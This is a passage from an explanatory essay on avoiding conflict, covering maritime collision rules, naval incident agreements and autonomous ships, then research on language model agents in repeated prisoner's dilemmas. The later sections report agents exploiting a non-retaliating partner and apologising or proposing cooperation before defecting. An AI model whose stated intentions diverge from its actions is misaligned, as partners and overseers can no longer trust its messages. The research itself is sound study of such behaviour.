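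Officers may also disagree about whether there is any danger. Under Rule 7, reproduced in Western Australia's *Prevention of Collisions at Sea Regulations 1983*, an officer who is in doubt must assume that there is a risk of collision. The more cautious officer can therefore take the risk seriously without first persuading the other.

Clear roles can be enough for two vessels to avoid each other without exchanging messages. *Interaction-Aware Sampling-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Surface Vessels in Urban Waterways* (2026) reports ten head-on and ten crossing encounters between two autonomous vessels, with no collisions or rule violations. In the head-on encounter it describes, each vessel planned half of the avoiding manoeuvre and predicted that the other would do the same. In the crossing encounter, the give-way vessel made most of the manoeuvre. But both vessels used the same planning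 software, which made each one's behaviour easier for the other to predict.

The roles become less clear when more than two ships are involved. *Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines* (2026) points out that the COLREGs provide rules only for pairs of vessels, and proposes a way to extend them to any number. Under the pairwise rules alone, a ship between two others may have to hold its course for one and turn for the other.

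### Sound signals and the five blasts of doubt

Rule 34 provides a small vocabulary of whistle signals for ships that can see each other. A short blast lasts about a second and a prolonged one four to six seconds. The table combines the summary in IALACOLREG's *Manoeuvring and Warning Signals* with the wording on My Sailing Course:

| Signal | Meaning |
|---|---|
| One short | I am turning to starboard |
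| Two short | I am turning to port |
| Three short | My engines are running astern |
| Two prolonged, one short | I intend to overtake you on your starboard side |
| Two prolonged, two short | I intend to overtake you on your port side |
| Prolonged, short, prolonged, short | I agree to be overtaken |
| At least five short and rapid | I don't understand you, or I doubt you are doing enough to avoid a collision |

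The first three signals report a manoeuvre that the ship is already making, so the other crew can check them by watching. The overtaking signals are requests, which ships use in narrow channels when the ship ahead has to make room. The crew ahead can agree and move over, or sound the five short blasts if they think passing is unsafe. A crew that has agreed to a close pass is less likely to mistake it for recklessness.

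The United States uses a different system on its inland waters. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2013), one short blast can mean "I intend to overtake you on your starboard side", and the other ship agrees by sounding a similar signal. This reply also confirms which proposal the other ship heard. Crews have to know which rules apply, because at sea a ship sounds the same single blast to report that it is turning.

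The five short blasts are the most useful signal for keeping a conflict from growing, because a ship can use them to express doubt before anyone is harmed.

Suppose the autonomous ship sounds five blasts because the crewed ship hasn't turned. If the crew hadn't noticed the autonomous ship, the blasts alert them to it. If they had already started a slow turn, they can make it sharper and confirm it with one short blast. They don't have to admit a mistake in either case. If they do nothing, inattention becomes a less likely explanation, and the autonomous ship has a stronger reason to take avoiding action itself.

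A ship has little reason to send this signal dishonestly, since both sides want to avoid a collision. But a crew that hears it can't tell whether the other ship doesn't understand their plan or understands it and thinks it inadequate. The crewed ship in the example also might not hear the signal at first, because the technical annex to the COLREGs puts the range of the largest ships' whistles at about two nautical miles. A ship can add flashes of light, but neither blasts nor flashes can explain what the doubt is about.

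### Agreeing manoeuvres by radio

Radio reaches further and lets officers explain themselves. *From Voice to Mutual Understanding* (2025) describes voice radio as essential for sharing intentions and resolving conflicts between ships. Officers can use it to confirm that they will follow the rules or to agree on an exception.

An exception to the COLREGs can benefit both ships. Wang and colleagues describe earlier research in which ships negotiated when following the rules would be inefficient, for example because a ship was close to its next planned turn. A stand-on ship might lose very little by moving out of the way when the give-way ship would otherwise have to make a long detour.

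Departing from the rules is also dangerous. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) cites an analysis of 513 reported collisions in which violations of the COLREGs were the largest contributing factor. The analysis doesn't show how risky a typical departure is, because collision reports leave out departures that ended safely. The review adds that many of the rules are ambiguous, so some violations may have begun as honest differences of interpretation.

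*Ship-to-ship dialogues and agreements for collision risk reduction* makes a similar point about officers who assess the same encounter differently. It proposes that the officers compare their information before choosing a manoeuvre, using a structured dialogue over the Automatic Identification System (AIS), which ships already use to broadcast their identity and position.

Speech is a less reliable way for ships to signal. *Voice and Text Messaging in Ship Communication*, by Porathe, Eklund and Goransson, notes that misunderstandings over voice radio have been a root cause of accidents. The International Maritime Organization, the United Nations agency for shipping, has produced a set of standard phrases, but studies show that crews don't commonly use them. Differences in pronunciation add to the problem. The paper compared text and voice for giving ships pilotage advice from land, and found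 that text carried a lower risk of misinterpretation. It suggests text for communication that isn't urgent, which would exclude the last minutes before a collision.

A misheard radio agreement can be more dangerous than no agreement. Two ships meeting head-on would normally both turn to starboard. If one officer proposes that they both turn to port, but the other mishears and follows the normal rule, the ships turn towards the same side. The same thing can happen if a third ship answers the call. Radio is therefore safer for confirming what the rules already require than for agreeing on an exception, unless both ships first identify each other and repeat the plan.

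### Agreements between rival navies

Merchant crews want to avoid a collision, but rival warships sometimes take risks on purpose. Pedrozo (2012), in *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*, describes nearly a decade of close passes, deliberate bumping and mock attacks between American and Soviet forces. Soviet warships collided with the destroyer USS Walker as it tried to stop them from disrupting an aircraft carrier's flights. In May 1968 a Soviet bomber making repeated passes close to another carrier, the USS Essex, crashed into the Norwegian Sea, killing its whole crew.

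The United States had proposed talks two months earlier. The Soviet Union accepted in November 1970, according to FAS, the Federation of American Scientists, and the two countries signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in May 1972. It had several parts:

- Ships and aircraft must not simulate attacks on each other, for instance by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes. They must not shine searchlights at each other either, as *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet* explains.
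- Ships in sight of each other must signal their manoeuvres and intentions with agreed flags, sounds and lights.
- Each side should normally give three to five days' notice of activities that could endanger ships or aircraft.
- The navies report incidents through their naval attachés, the officers posted to each other's capitals, and meet every year to review how the agreement is working.

FAS adds that a 1973 protocol extended the ban on simulated attacks to non-military ships. The agreement had no rules for encounters between submarines because the United States did not want any.

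The ban on aiming weapons makes a real attack easier to recognise. When crews routinely aim guns at each other to harass, an aimed gun is weak evidence that an attack is coming, but a captain who waits to find out may lose the ship. Captains face fewer false alarms once both navies stop. The attachés let a navy complain about a dangerous manoeuvre without its ships having to respond with another.

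This system came under strain in 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. The Naval Historical Foundation's *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (2022) recounts that the United States accused Soviet ships and aircraft of six violations around the USS Harlan County between 11 and 18 April. Navy officials protested to the Soviet attaché in Washington. After two more incidents that month, the head of the US Navy considered postponing the annual review in Moscow. Postponement would have shown American anger, but also closed a channel for resolving the dispute when both sides needed it.

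The agreement outlasted the Soviet Union. The American and Russian navies reaffirmed it in Naples in June 2016 after several aggressive encounters, according to Stars and Stripes' *Navy chief* (2016). MilitarySpot's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual Consultations* (2021) shows them signing documents at another review in Moscow in May 2021. Its survival is good evidence that both navies valued it, but weaker evidence that it prevented incidents. The two countries signed it while relations were improving, which could have reduced harassment anyway, and the encounters before the 2016 meeting show that it did not stop deliberate provocation. It probably helps most with accidents and misreadings, which neither side wants.

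The Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea (CUES) is a legally non-binding agreement covering naval ships and aircraft that meet unexpectedly outside territorial waters. The 21 members of the Western Pacific Naval Symposium approved it in April 2014. *Managing unplanned encounters at sea* (Le Mière, 2014) reports that they had discussed it since 2000 and that China was the only member to reject it in 2012.

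CUES gives crews who may not share a language a set of short standard phrases. For example, "alpha" means that divers are in the water, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Asia-Pacific navies sign agreement to improve communication*. A crew that hears it has an innocent explanation for why the other ship isn't moving, and a reason to keep clear. The code also advises commanders to avoid acts that others could take for an attack, such as aiming guns or fire-control radar at another ship.

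An analyst quoted in gCaptain's *Pacific accord on maritime code could help prevent conflicts* called CUES "a much needed de-escalation mechanism" and thought its lack of legal force would give China and other countries more flexibility. That may have made the code easier to sign, but it also means a navy can ignore it without breaking the law. Naval Today's *U.S. 7th Fleet Ships Emphasize Codes for Unplanned Encounters at Sea Training* confirms that American crews practised using it. Such training shows that a navy takes the code seriously, but it is not evidence that incidents have become rarer. CUES also has no equivalent of the annual meetings at which American and Soviet naval officers could go through specific complaints.

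### Autonomous ships

In May 2026, the IMO adopted a voluntary international code for autonomous merchant ships, which took effect for cargo ships on 1 July. IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026) sets out the next steps. The organisation expects to adopt a mandatory version by July 2030, which would come into force on 1 January 2032. Its safety committee is due to start planning a trial period for the voluntary code when it meets from 14 to 18 December 2026.

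Under the text in the IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th session* (2026), autonomous ships should follow the COLREGs and have no privileges over conventional ships. A person must be able to override the navigation system immediately, and a human master remains responsible for the ship, whether on board or ashore. The navigation chapter does not require autonomous ships to exchange intentions with other ships beyond what the COLREGs require.

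The code does require remote operations centres to keep their data in tamper-proof storage. These records could help investigators establish what an autonomous ship had planned before an incident, but they won't help the other crew during the encounter unless the ship also shares its plans.

Wang and colleagues designed a way for an autonomous ship to negotiate with a crewed one. In their test, the crewed ship in the crossing described earlier fails to give way. An ordinary autonomous ship would eventually move out of the way, but theirs sends a structured message proposing how far the crewed ship should turn, and the two exchange offers until they agree. The message types include "Inform", "Request" and "Doubt", which expresses uncertainty, asks for clarification and, unlike the five blasts, requires a reply.

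In the first round, the autonomous ship proposed that the crewed ship turn 40.6° to starboard, and the crewed ship offered 30°. The software had estimated that the crew would be willing to turn about 35°. It raised this estimate to 41° after the offer, because it assumes that crews usually open a little below what they will accept. It assigns the next concession to the side that would lose less by accepting the other's offer, relative to what that side would lose if the talks failed.

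Wang and colleagues report that the method resolved encounters that had previously gone wrong and spared the autonomous ship unnecessary manoeuvres. But a licensed captain from their own team made the crewed ship's decisions. A real crew that has failed to give way may not be watching, and so may also miss a message.

A crew that wanted to turn less could also exploit the software's assumptions by starting with a low offer. By the study's probabilities, an opening offer of 15° would have lowered the estimate of what the crew would accept to about 28°. The software limits the harm by checking that any offer leaves a safe passing distance. If time runs out, Rule 17 still requires the stand-on ship to help avoid a collision.

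Other developers want autonomous ships to talk to crews directly. SWZ|Maritime's *UK trials voice for uncrewed vessels* (2025) describes sea trials near Plymouth and Portsmouth of Marine AI's voice system, which uses language models to understand and produce speech. The system would let an uncrewed vessel answer questions from any ship with a radio, but accents and misheard words would still cause problems. Structured messages avoid those problems but need compatible equipment. The IMO expects rules to take effect in January 2028 that allow ships to use a new data exchange system instead of AIS. The new system can carry more data and authenticate it, which would make it harder for one ship to impersonate another.

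## Do language model agents forgive a defection?

A language model generates each move from the rules of the game and the moves so far. Researchers have to let it play many times to find out how it responds to a defection, because it has no forgiveness rate *g* that they can look up. The result can change with the instructions, the opponent and the amount of history the model is given.

### One defection against GPT-4

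*Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and four other early models in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. The models were told how many rounds there would be. One opponent was a program that defected in round 1 and cooperated in every later round. GPT-4 cooperated in round 1 and then defected in all nine remaining rounds.

GPT-4 remained reluctant to forgive when Akata and colleagues reordered and relabelled the options, changed the cover story and lengthened the game, so the wording of the prompt doesn't seem to explain its reluctance. But when they told it that the other player sometimes makes mistakes, it started cooperating again. People in the Harvard experiments also forgave more first defections when errors were possible.

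The test gave GPT-4 little reason to forgive, because the program never retaliated. Defecting against a cooperator earned 10 points and mutual cooperation earned 8, so GPT-4 earned 90 points from its nine defections, when cooperating from round 2 on would have earned it 72. When the researchers told it exactly what the program would do, it defected in all ten rounds. The result shows that GPT-4 would exploit a harmless partner after one offence, but not how it would treat a partner that retaliates.

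### Claude, GPT and Gemini in tournaments

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, used opponents that retaliate. They ran seven tournaments with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. In most of them, two models competed against classical strategies such as tit for tat and Pavlov. Matches could end at random after each round, with a probability the models knew.

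In one tournament, three models played each other, a program that used Bayes' rule to guess its opponent's strategy, and a player that moved at random. There was a 10% chance of the match ending after each round. The table shows how often each model cooperated, depending on what had happened in the round before:

| Previous round | Claude 3 Haiku | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
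| The model cooperated, the other defected | 62.6% | 47.3% | 9.1% |
| The model defected, the other cooperated | 64.7% | 32.3% | 15.9% |
| Both defected | 39.7% | 16.3% | 15.1% |

The first row measures forgiveness. With a 10% chance of the match ending, the largest safe value of *g* is about 26%, so Claude and GPT forgave more than was safe. But the models rarely defected in this tournament. Claude went from four copies to five, GPT fell from four to three, and Gemini, which forgave least, rose to six. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, so differences this small could be luck.

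The same models forgave much less when they played against the classical strategies. In games with the same 10% chance of ending, GPT-4o-mini cooperated after 15.5% of betrayals and Gemini after 3.4%. When the researchers kept putting a random player back into that tournament, the rates rose to 23.4% and 11.0%. The models may have been allowing for noise, but forgiving a random player gains nothing, because its next move doesn't depend on its opponent's moves.

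When each round had a 75% chance of being the last, agents could not gain by cooperating. Gemini cooperated in 2.2% of its moves and grew from 2 to 16 of the 24 players. GPT-4o-mini cooperated in 95.7% of its moves and died out. It often wrote about building trust when explaining its moves, even when there would probably be no next round.

### How a longer memory can reduce cooperation

A model's prompt can contain an exact list of old offences, which people tend to forget. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how such a list affects cooperation. Copies of the same model played each other for up to 500 rounds, with a 99% chance of another round each time. The researchers varied how many past rounds the copies could see, from 0 to 80. They told the models to aim for the highest long-term total and to write out their reasoning before each move.

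Seven models played the prisoner's dilemma and three other games. In the public goods game, three players decide whether to contribute to a common pot. In the traveller's dilemma, two players each name a price, and the one who names the lower price earns more. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest and the other whether to share the returns. The table shows cooperation rates when the models could see 2 past rounds and when they could see 80:

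| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 92% → 21% | 44% → 5% | 42% → 3% | 29% → 3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100% → 100% | 75% → 4% | 93% → 13% | 93% → 7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 51% → 7% |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 100% → 100% | 83% → 46% | 99% → 100% | 45% → 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 100% → 100% | 74% → 53% | 70% → 35% | 51% → 10% |
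| Mistral-7B | 97% → 85% | 75% → 50% | 25% → 17% | 38% → 35% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 100% → 100% | 99% → 98% | 89% → 8% | 98% → 98% |

The researchers counted a decline in cooperation with longer histories in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation fell the most, from 92.1% to 20.6%. But five of the seven models cooperated in nearly every round of that game, however much history they saw, so most of the evidence for the decline comes from the other three games.

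Liu and colleagues think that the decline begins when a model occasionally defects and the other copy retaliates. Both moves stay in the prompt as long as the model can see that far back, and they make further defection more likely. If it can see only two rounds, both moves soon drop out of the prompt, so a short memory works like forgiveness. A model still needs some memory, because without any it can't reciprocate. In most cases, the models cooperated far less when they saw no history than when they saw two rounds.

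The researchers tested this explanation in four ways. First, they changed the content of the history without changing its length. In the trust game, models saw 80 rounds, but 78 of them were invented rounds of mutual cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models tested, so the record of defections must have caused much of the decline. Using this as a remedy would be risky, because an agent shown a falsely clean record would also trust a partner that had been exploiting it.

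In the next experiment, copies that saw 2 past rounds played with copies that saw 80. The copies with the longer memory cooperated less. For Llama-4-Scout in the trust game, the gap was 28 percentage points. In the public goods game, a single GPT-OSS-20B copy with a short memory cooperated 33 points more than its two long-memory partners. This fits the explanation, but the more forgiving copies also kept helping partners that did less in return.

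In the third test, the models chose their moves without writing out any reasoning, and cooperation usually declined less. In the trust game with 80 visible rounds, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated every time without written reasoning, compared with 6.9% of the time with it. The researchers suggest that written reasoning lets a model list past defections, which makes retaliation easier to justify. Llama's difference was largest in this game, though, and some results went the other way. In the public goods game, Gemma-3-12B earned about 1.3 points a round with written reasoning. Without it, the model earned about 1 point, the amount players earn when nobody contributes, at nearly every history length.

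Finally, Liu and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on reasoning from the public goods game that looked ahead to future rounds. With 80 visible rounds, its cooperation rose from 50% to almost 100% in that game, from 85% to 100% in the prisoner's dilemma and from 35% to 100% in the trust game. The improvement carried over to games outside the training data, but the model may simply have learned to cooperate, since 98% of the training examples ended in cooperation. They chose the examples for their reasoning, not for the final move, but acknowledge that the two are hard to separate. The trained model played only copies of itself, so nobody knows whether it would still defend itself against a defector.

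Deleting the record of a partner's defections doesn't always restore cooperation. In *Strategic Amnesia in LLM Agents playing the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Monoli, Sciangula and colleagues, 2026), four models played 20 rounds against a program that always defected. When the researchers removed the record of its defections late in the game, cooperation fell by 5.1 percentage points, about the same as when they changed nothing. The program went on defecting, so the models quickly saw new evidence against it. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether models forgive a partner that stops defecting.

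A longer history can even lead a model back to cooperation. In *Nicer Than Humans* (Fontana, Pierri and Aiello, 2024), Llama 2 turned to steady defection after 5 to 10 rounds. It kept defecting when it could see only the last ten rounds, but when it could see the whole game, it drifted back to full cooperation by about round 50. The researchers suspected that it was bad at extracting useful information from long prompts, so apparent forgiveness may sometimes be a failure to keep track of the game.

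### Strategies that models write in advance

A model can also write a complete strategy before the game starts, which lets its owner check how the strategy handles an accident. *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (Willis and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of such strategies, and Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated it with four newer models.

Each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies and turned them into programs, which played matches of 1,000 rounds. Zúñiga Bolívar then simulated populations of 12 agents, initially four with each attitude. Attitudes that scored well tended to spread until all 12 agents had the same one. In half of the conditions, each move had a 10% chance of being switched to its opposite.

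The researchers requested the strategies in three ways. The default prompt asked directly for a prisoner's dilemma strategy. The second described a real-world situation, such as a trade negotiation, without using terms from game theory. The third had the model criticise and rewrite its first attempt. The table shows the share of populations that ended up entirely aggressive, first without noise and then with it:

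| Model | Default | Real-world story | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% → 24% | 5% → 28% | 23% → 29% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% → 20% | 24% → 40% | 21% → 36% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% → 31% | 19% → 36% | 27% → 32% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2% → 14% | 12% → 31% | 4% → 25% |

Noise increased the share of aggressive populations in all 12 cases. If attitudes spread by chance, regardless of scores, a third of the populations would become aggressive. Most of the results with noise are a little below that, so noise mainly removed the advantage of cooperative strategies without giving aggressive ones much of an advantage.

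Zúñiga Bolívar expects any strategy that resembles tit for tat to be somewhat sensitive to noise. But the study reports results for whole populations, so it doesn't show which strategies forgave defections or whether any acted contritely.

Noise did more damage when most agents started out aggressive. With eight of the 12 agents starting that way, Claude Sonnet 4.6's default strategies produced aggressive populations 12% of the time without noise and 60% of the time with it.

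Newer models don't clearly handle noise better than older ones. Averaged over the three prompts, noise reduced the share of cooperative populations by 6 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and by 13 for its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but this difference is not statistically significant. Noise also increased the share of aggressive populations more for the newer model, by 17 points compared with 12 for the older one.

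### When a binding agreement works better

Agents don't have to rely on forgiveness if they can make binding agreements. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared several ways to support cooperation in the same four kinds of game. They used six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, and told each to maximise its own points. Unlike in *The Memory Curse*, different models played each other.

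The next table gives the average payoff on a scale where 0 means that everyone defects and 100 that everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulation in which users switch to the models that score best:

| Arrangement | All six models equally common | After users switch |
|---|---|---|
| A single round with no support | 7 | 2 |
| Repetition with the same partner | 59 | 99 |
| New partners, whose own records are visible | 32 | not tested |
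| New partners, with their past partners' records too | 23 | not tested |
| A mediator | 70 | 100 |
| A contract | 80 | 100 |

A mediator is a third party that plays for any player that delegates to it, following a plan that everyone can read. For example, it might cooperate if both players delegate and defect if only one does. Under that plan, a player that delegates can't be exploited.

A contract sets payments that depend on the players' moves. In its prisoner's dilemma, *CoopEval* gives each player 2 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 points and the cooperator gets 0. Suppose the players agree that anyone who defects against a cooperator must pay the cooperator 2 points. The defector then keeps 1 point and the cooperator gets 2. Each player now earns 2 points by cooperating and 1 by defecting, whatever the other player does.

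This contract would also deal with accidental defections, although Tewolde and colleagues did not include any. If A defects by mistake, it pays 2 points, and B ends up with what it would have had if A had cooperated, so B has no loss to recover and doesn't need to find out what A intended.

The models themselves proposed mediators and contracts and voted on them. Contracts did better than mediators in the mixed group mainly because two weaker models, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B, often failed to delegate to the winning mediator. Contracts, mediators and plain repetition all came close to full cooperation once the simulated users had switched to better-scoring models. Binding agreements therefore helped most when some partners were unreliable. However, the simulated users could only choose among these six models, none of which was built to exploit the others.

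Records of past conduct helped much less, even when they contained enough information to judge a partner's standing. The fourth arrangement also showed how the partner's earlier partners had behaved, but the models cooperated less with this extra information. In both arrangements with new partners, the models defected 80% to 100% of the time against a partner that had just defected.

Contracts have other drawbacks. Like apology fees, they need an enforcer and an agreed record of who defected. They can also divide the gains unequally. When contracts were available, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 114 on the scale of 100, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Tewolde and colleagues describe as sometimes overly nice, averaged 56. Agents also can't write a contract for every small harm that might happen.

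A binding agreement makes most sense when agents can foresee the likely harm and check whether it occurred, and when they meet too rarely for retaliation to deter it. Agents using the default strategies that fared badly under noise would also have less need to forgive if compensation were automatic. Forgiveness remains necessary for harms that no agreement covers, or that are too small to justify enforcing one.

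### Why the results differ

Models differ widely in how often they cooperate. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models from seven developers. Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. A finding about one model may not apply to its successor, because cooperation fell from 50.3% to 1.5% across generations of OpenAI's small models and rose from 8.3% to 56.8% across Google's.

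Cooperation also depends on the rules of the experiment. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% of the time in Affonso's tests, where games had a fixed length, and 85% of the time in one of Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournaments, where there was always a good chance of another round. The opponents also differed, so the known ending probably explains only part of the gap. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than half of its games up to round 9 but never in round 10, the last round, whereas Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in that round. A model like Gemini 3 Pro might forgive a defection in the middle of a game because it can still benefit from cooperation in later rounds, and stop forgiving near the end.

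A model can also look more or less forgiving depending on its opponents. In Singh (2025), *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, models played against 240 classical strategies and were both generous and ready to retaliate. This doesn't contradict the GPT-4 result, since many classical strategies punish an agent that keeps defecting. Communication also matters. In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026), one type of agent returned to cooperation after 9% of mutual defections when it could not send messages and 22% when it could.

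Games between copies of one model are especially hard to interpret. When GPT-4 played itself, neither copy ever defected, so the game did not reveal that GPT-4 would punish a single defection for nine rounds. Likewise, the five models that cooperated in practically every round of the prisoner's dilemma in *The Memory Curse* faced almost no defections. They might forgive a defection, or they might stop cooperating for good after the first accidental one.

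*From Apology to Action*, which lets agents apologise, also pairs copies of the same underlying model. Copies tend to interpret the same history in the same way, which may help them coordinate in ways that different models can't. Tests between copies also can't show whether a forgiving model is easy to exploit, because two peaceful copies never try to exploit each other.

A more informative test would use three scripted partners. One would defect once and then play tit for tat, so that forgiving it would raise the model's score. Another would defect every other round, to test whether the model can be exploited. The third would be programmed to cooperate every round, but some of its moves would be switched at random. A model that forgives well should restore cooperation with the first and third without letting the second score more than it would by cooperating.

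## Do apologies from language model agents predict what they do next?

An apology helps an injured agent predict the other's next move only if agents that apologise then cooperate more often than agents that don't. A language model can write an apology whatever it does next, and it may lack the reluctance to lie that made people's claims informative in the Nottingham experiment. Several studies from 2026 compared what models wrote with what they then did.

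### Who apologised

Between August and October 2026, *From Apology to Action* tested four models: GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Mistral Large 3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers told two copies of a model how the last round of a prisoner's dilemma had ended, rather than waiting for a conflict to arise. Each copy decided whether to apologise and, if so, wrote a message of up to 30 words. It also picked a reason for its decision from a list that included remorse, politeness and repairing trust. The copies then saw each other's messages and reasons and chose their next moves.

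The payoffs were penalty points, so lower scores were better. In the standard version, each agent got 2 points if both cooperated and 6 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 0 and the cooperator got 10. Two other versions raised the penalty for mutual defection to 8, and one of these, the "harsh" version, also raised the penalty for mutual cooperation to 5.

The study produced 8,640 records, each covering two agents. In 480 of them, the agents knew only the latest outcome and apologies were free. In 7,680, they also knew the outcome of the round before that and who had apologised for it. In the last 480, agents could add compensation to an apology.

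GPT-5.5 and Gemini apologised almost every time they had defected and rarely when they had not. The difference was weaker for Claude and Mistral. When agents knew only the latest outcome, Claude apologised in 17 of 30 cases where only it had defected and 6 of 30 where only the other agent had. Mistral apologised every time in both situations. With the extra round of history, Mistral was 11 percentage points more likely to apologise when only the other agent had defected than when only Mistral had.

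An apology from the victim could mislead agents that track each other's standing. If they count every apology as an admission of fault, an exploited Mistral agent that apologises would put itself in bad standing, and its partner could treat further defections as justified.

Whether Claude apologised also depended on who had apologised in the previous round. After defecting against a cooperator, it apologised about 70% of the time if both agents had apologised in that round, but 23% of the time if only Claude had. GPT-5.5 and Gemini apologised for their defections regardless of what had happened earlier.

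### What the apologisers did next

The table shows how often each agent cooperated in the next round after free apologies, with and without the extra history. The first two columns of figures cover cases where the apologiser had defected against a cooperator, and the last two cover cases where both had defected.

| Model | Apologiser, after one-sided defection | Injured agent | Apologiser, after mutual defection | Other agent |
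|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73% | 76% | 79% | 87% |
| GPT-5.5 | 96% | 66% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 46% | 99% | 100% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 48% | 21% | 49% | 50% |

GPT-5.5 and Gemini nearly always cooperated after apologising, as their apologies implied they would. But they apologised after almost every defection, so there were hardly any cases without an apology for comparison. A partner that knew which model it faced would have predicted cooperation without reading the message.

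Claude's apologies were better predictors of its next move. After defecting against a cooperator, Claude cooperated 73% of the time if it apologised and 41% if it didn't. After mutual defection, the figures were 79% and 51%. Some of the difference may come from the history of play, which affected Claude's apologies and could also have affected its moves. A partner that already knew the history might learn less from the apology than these figures suggest.

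After mutual defection, Mistral cooperated less often when it apologised (49% of the time) than when it didn't (94%). Its apologies after being exploited were no better a sign of cooperation. In all 30 trials without extra history, both agents apologised and then defected.

The low figures for injured agents don't necessarily mean that repair failed. When an offender cooperates and its victim defects, the defection may be the single retaliation that contrite tit for tat allows, or the start of a tit-for-tat feud. Each scenario ended after one move, so the study can't show whether Gemini's apologies led to a single retaliation or a feud.

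The reasons agents gave were also poor predictors of what they did next. When the offender chose "repair trust" as its reason after a one-sided defection, both agents cooperated in about 74% of Claude's trials and 23% of Mistral's.

Some mismatches between words and moves look like confusion about the game. The prompts called defection "Option A" and cooperation "Option B", but Claude sometimes treated Option A as the cooperative choice. After one defection it proposed, "Let's both cooperate with OptionA going forward", and both copies then defected. Claude did what it had proposed, but a partner relying on the word "cooperate" would have expected Option B. In another trial, Claude proposed Option B and then chose Option A. The study reports these exchanges as examples, without counts for each kind of mismatch.

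### Adding compensation

In the second experiment, an agent that apologised could take over some of the other agent's penalty points. None of the models did so when it had cooperated, and only Mistral did so after mutual defection. The next table covers the 30 trials per model in which the first agent had defected against a cooperator. The last three columns count only the trials with a transfer of points.

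| Model | Trials with a payment | Average payment | Payer cooperated | Injured agent cooperated | Both cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 29 | 4.4 points | 29 | 29 | 29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 | 5.0 points | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14 | 3.7 points | 5 | 6 | 3 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 30 | 3.5 points | 18 | 1 | 1 |

Payment therefore accompanied perfect cooperation in two models and very little cooperation in the other two. Mistral was the most willing to pay, but the injured agent, also a copy of Mistral, retaliated in 29 of 30 trials. After mutual defection, Mistral also paid every time, giving an average of 2 points, but both agents defected again in 21 of 30 trials.

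Both copies of Claude cooperated in 3 of 14 trials with a payment of points, compared with 9 of 16 with an apology alone. Claude's confusion over the options may partly explain the difference. In one trial, it handed over 2 points, recommended that both agents choose Option A, and then defected along with its partner.

Gemini's results are the best hint that payment can influence the injured agent. The offender cooperated in all 30 trials, whether or not it paid. The injured copy cooperated in all 8 trials with a payment but in only 4 of the 22 without one, a gap that is unlikely to be due to chance. A payment of 5 points also left each agent with 5 penalty points, which may have made the matter look settled.

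A free apology may also be less persuasive when the offender could have paid. In the first experiment, where nobody could pay, injured Gemini agents cooperated 46% of the time after an apology. In the second, they cooperated 18% of the time when the offender apologized but chose not to pay. The comparison is loose, since most agents in the first experiment saw an extra round of history.

On average, none of these sacrifices was large enough to show that an agent was not planning to exploit its partner. In the standard version, an agent that persuaded its partner to cooperate after mutual defection could defect again and get 0 penalty points instead of 6. In the other two versions, it would save 8 points. According to the theory of costly signals, an exploiter would sacrifice 3.5 to 5 points for that. The sacrifices also did not affect any later score. They only changed the penalties that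 the agents saw before choosing their next move, and the experiment ended after that move.

The agents chose whether to pay, so the trials with payments may have differed in other ways from those without. Researchers would have to assign payments at random to measure their effect. Both agents also ran on the same model, so the figures for injured agents show only how each model treats its own copies. GPT-5.5 might respond differently to an apology from Mistral.

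### Messages when moves can go wrong

*Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* followed agents over 30 rounds, long enough for a pair to stop cooperating and start again. Every agent ran on Gemma-3-12B, a fairly small model from Google, and each move had a 10% chance of being flipped. The payoffs were the usual prisoner's dilemma values of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The prompt gave the chance of another round as 70%, barely above the two thirds at which cooperating starts to score better than defecting against tit for tat.

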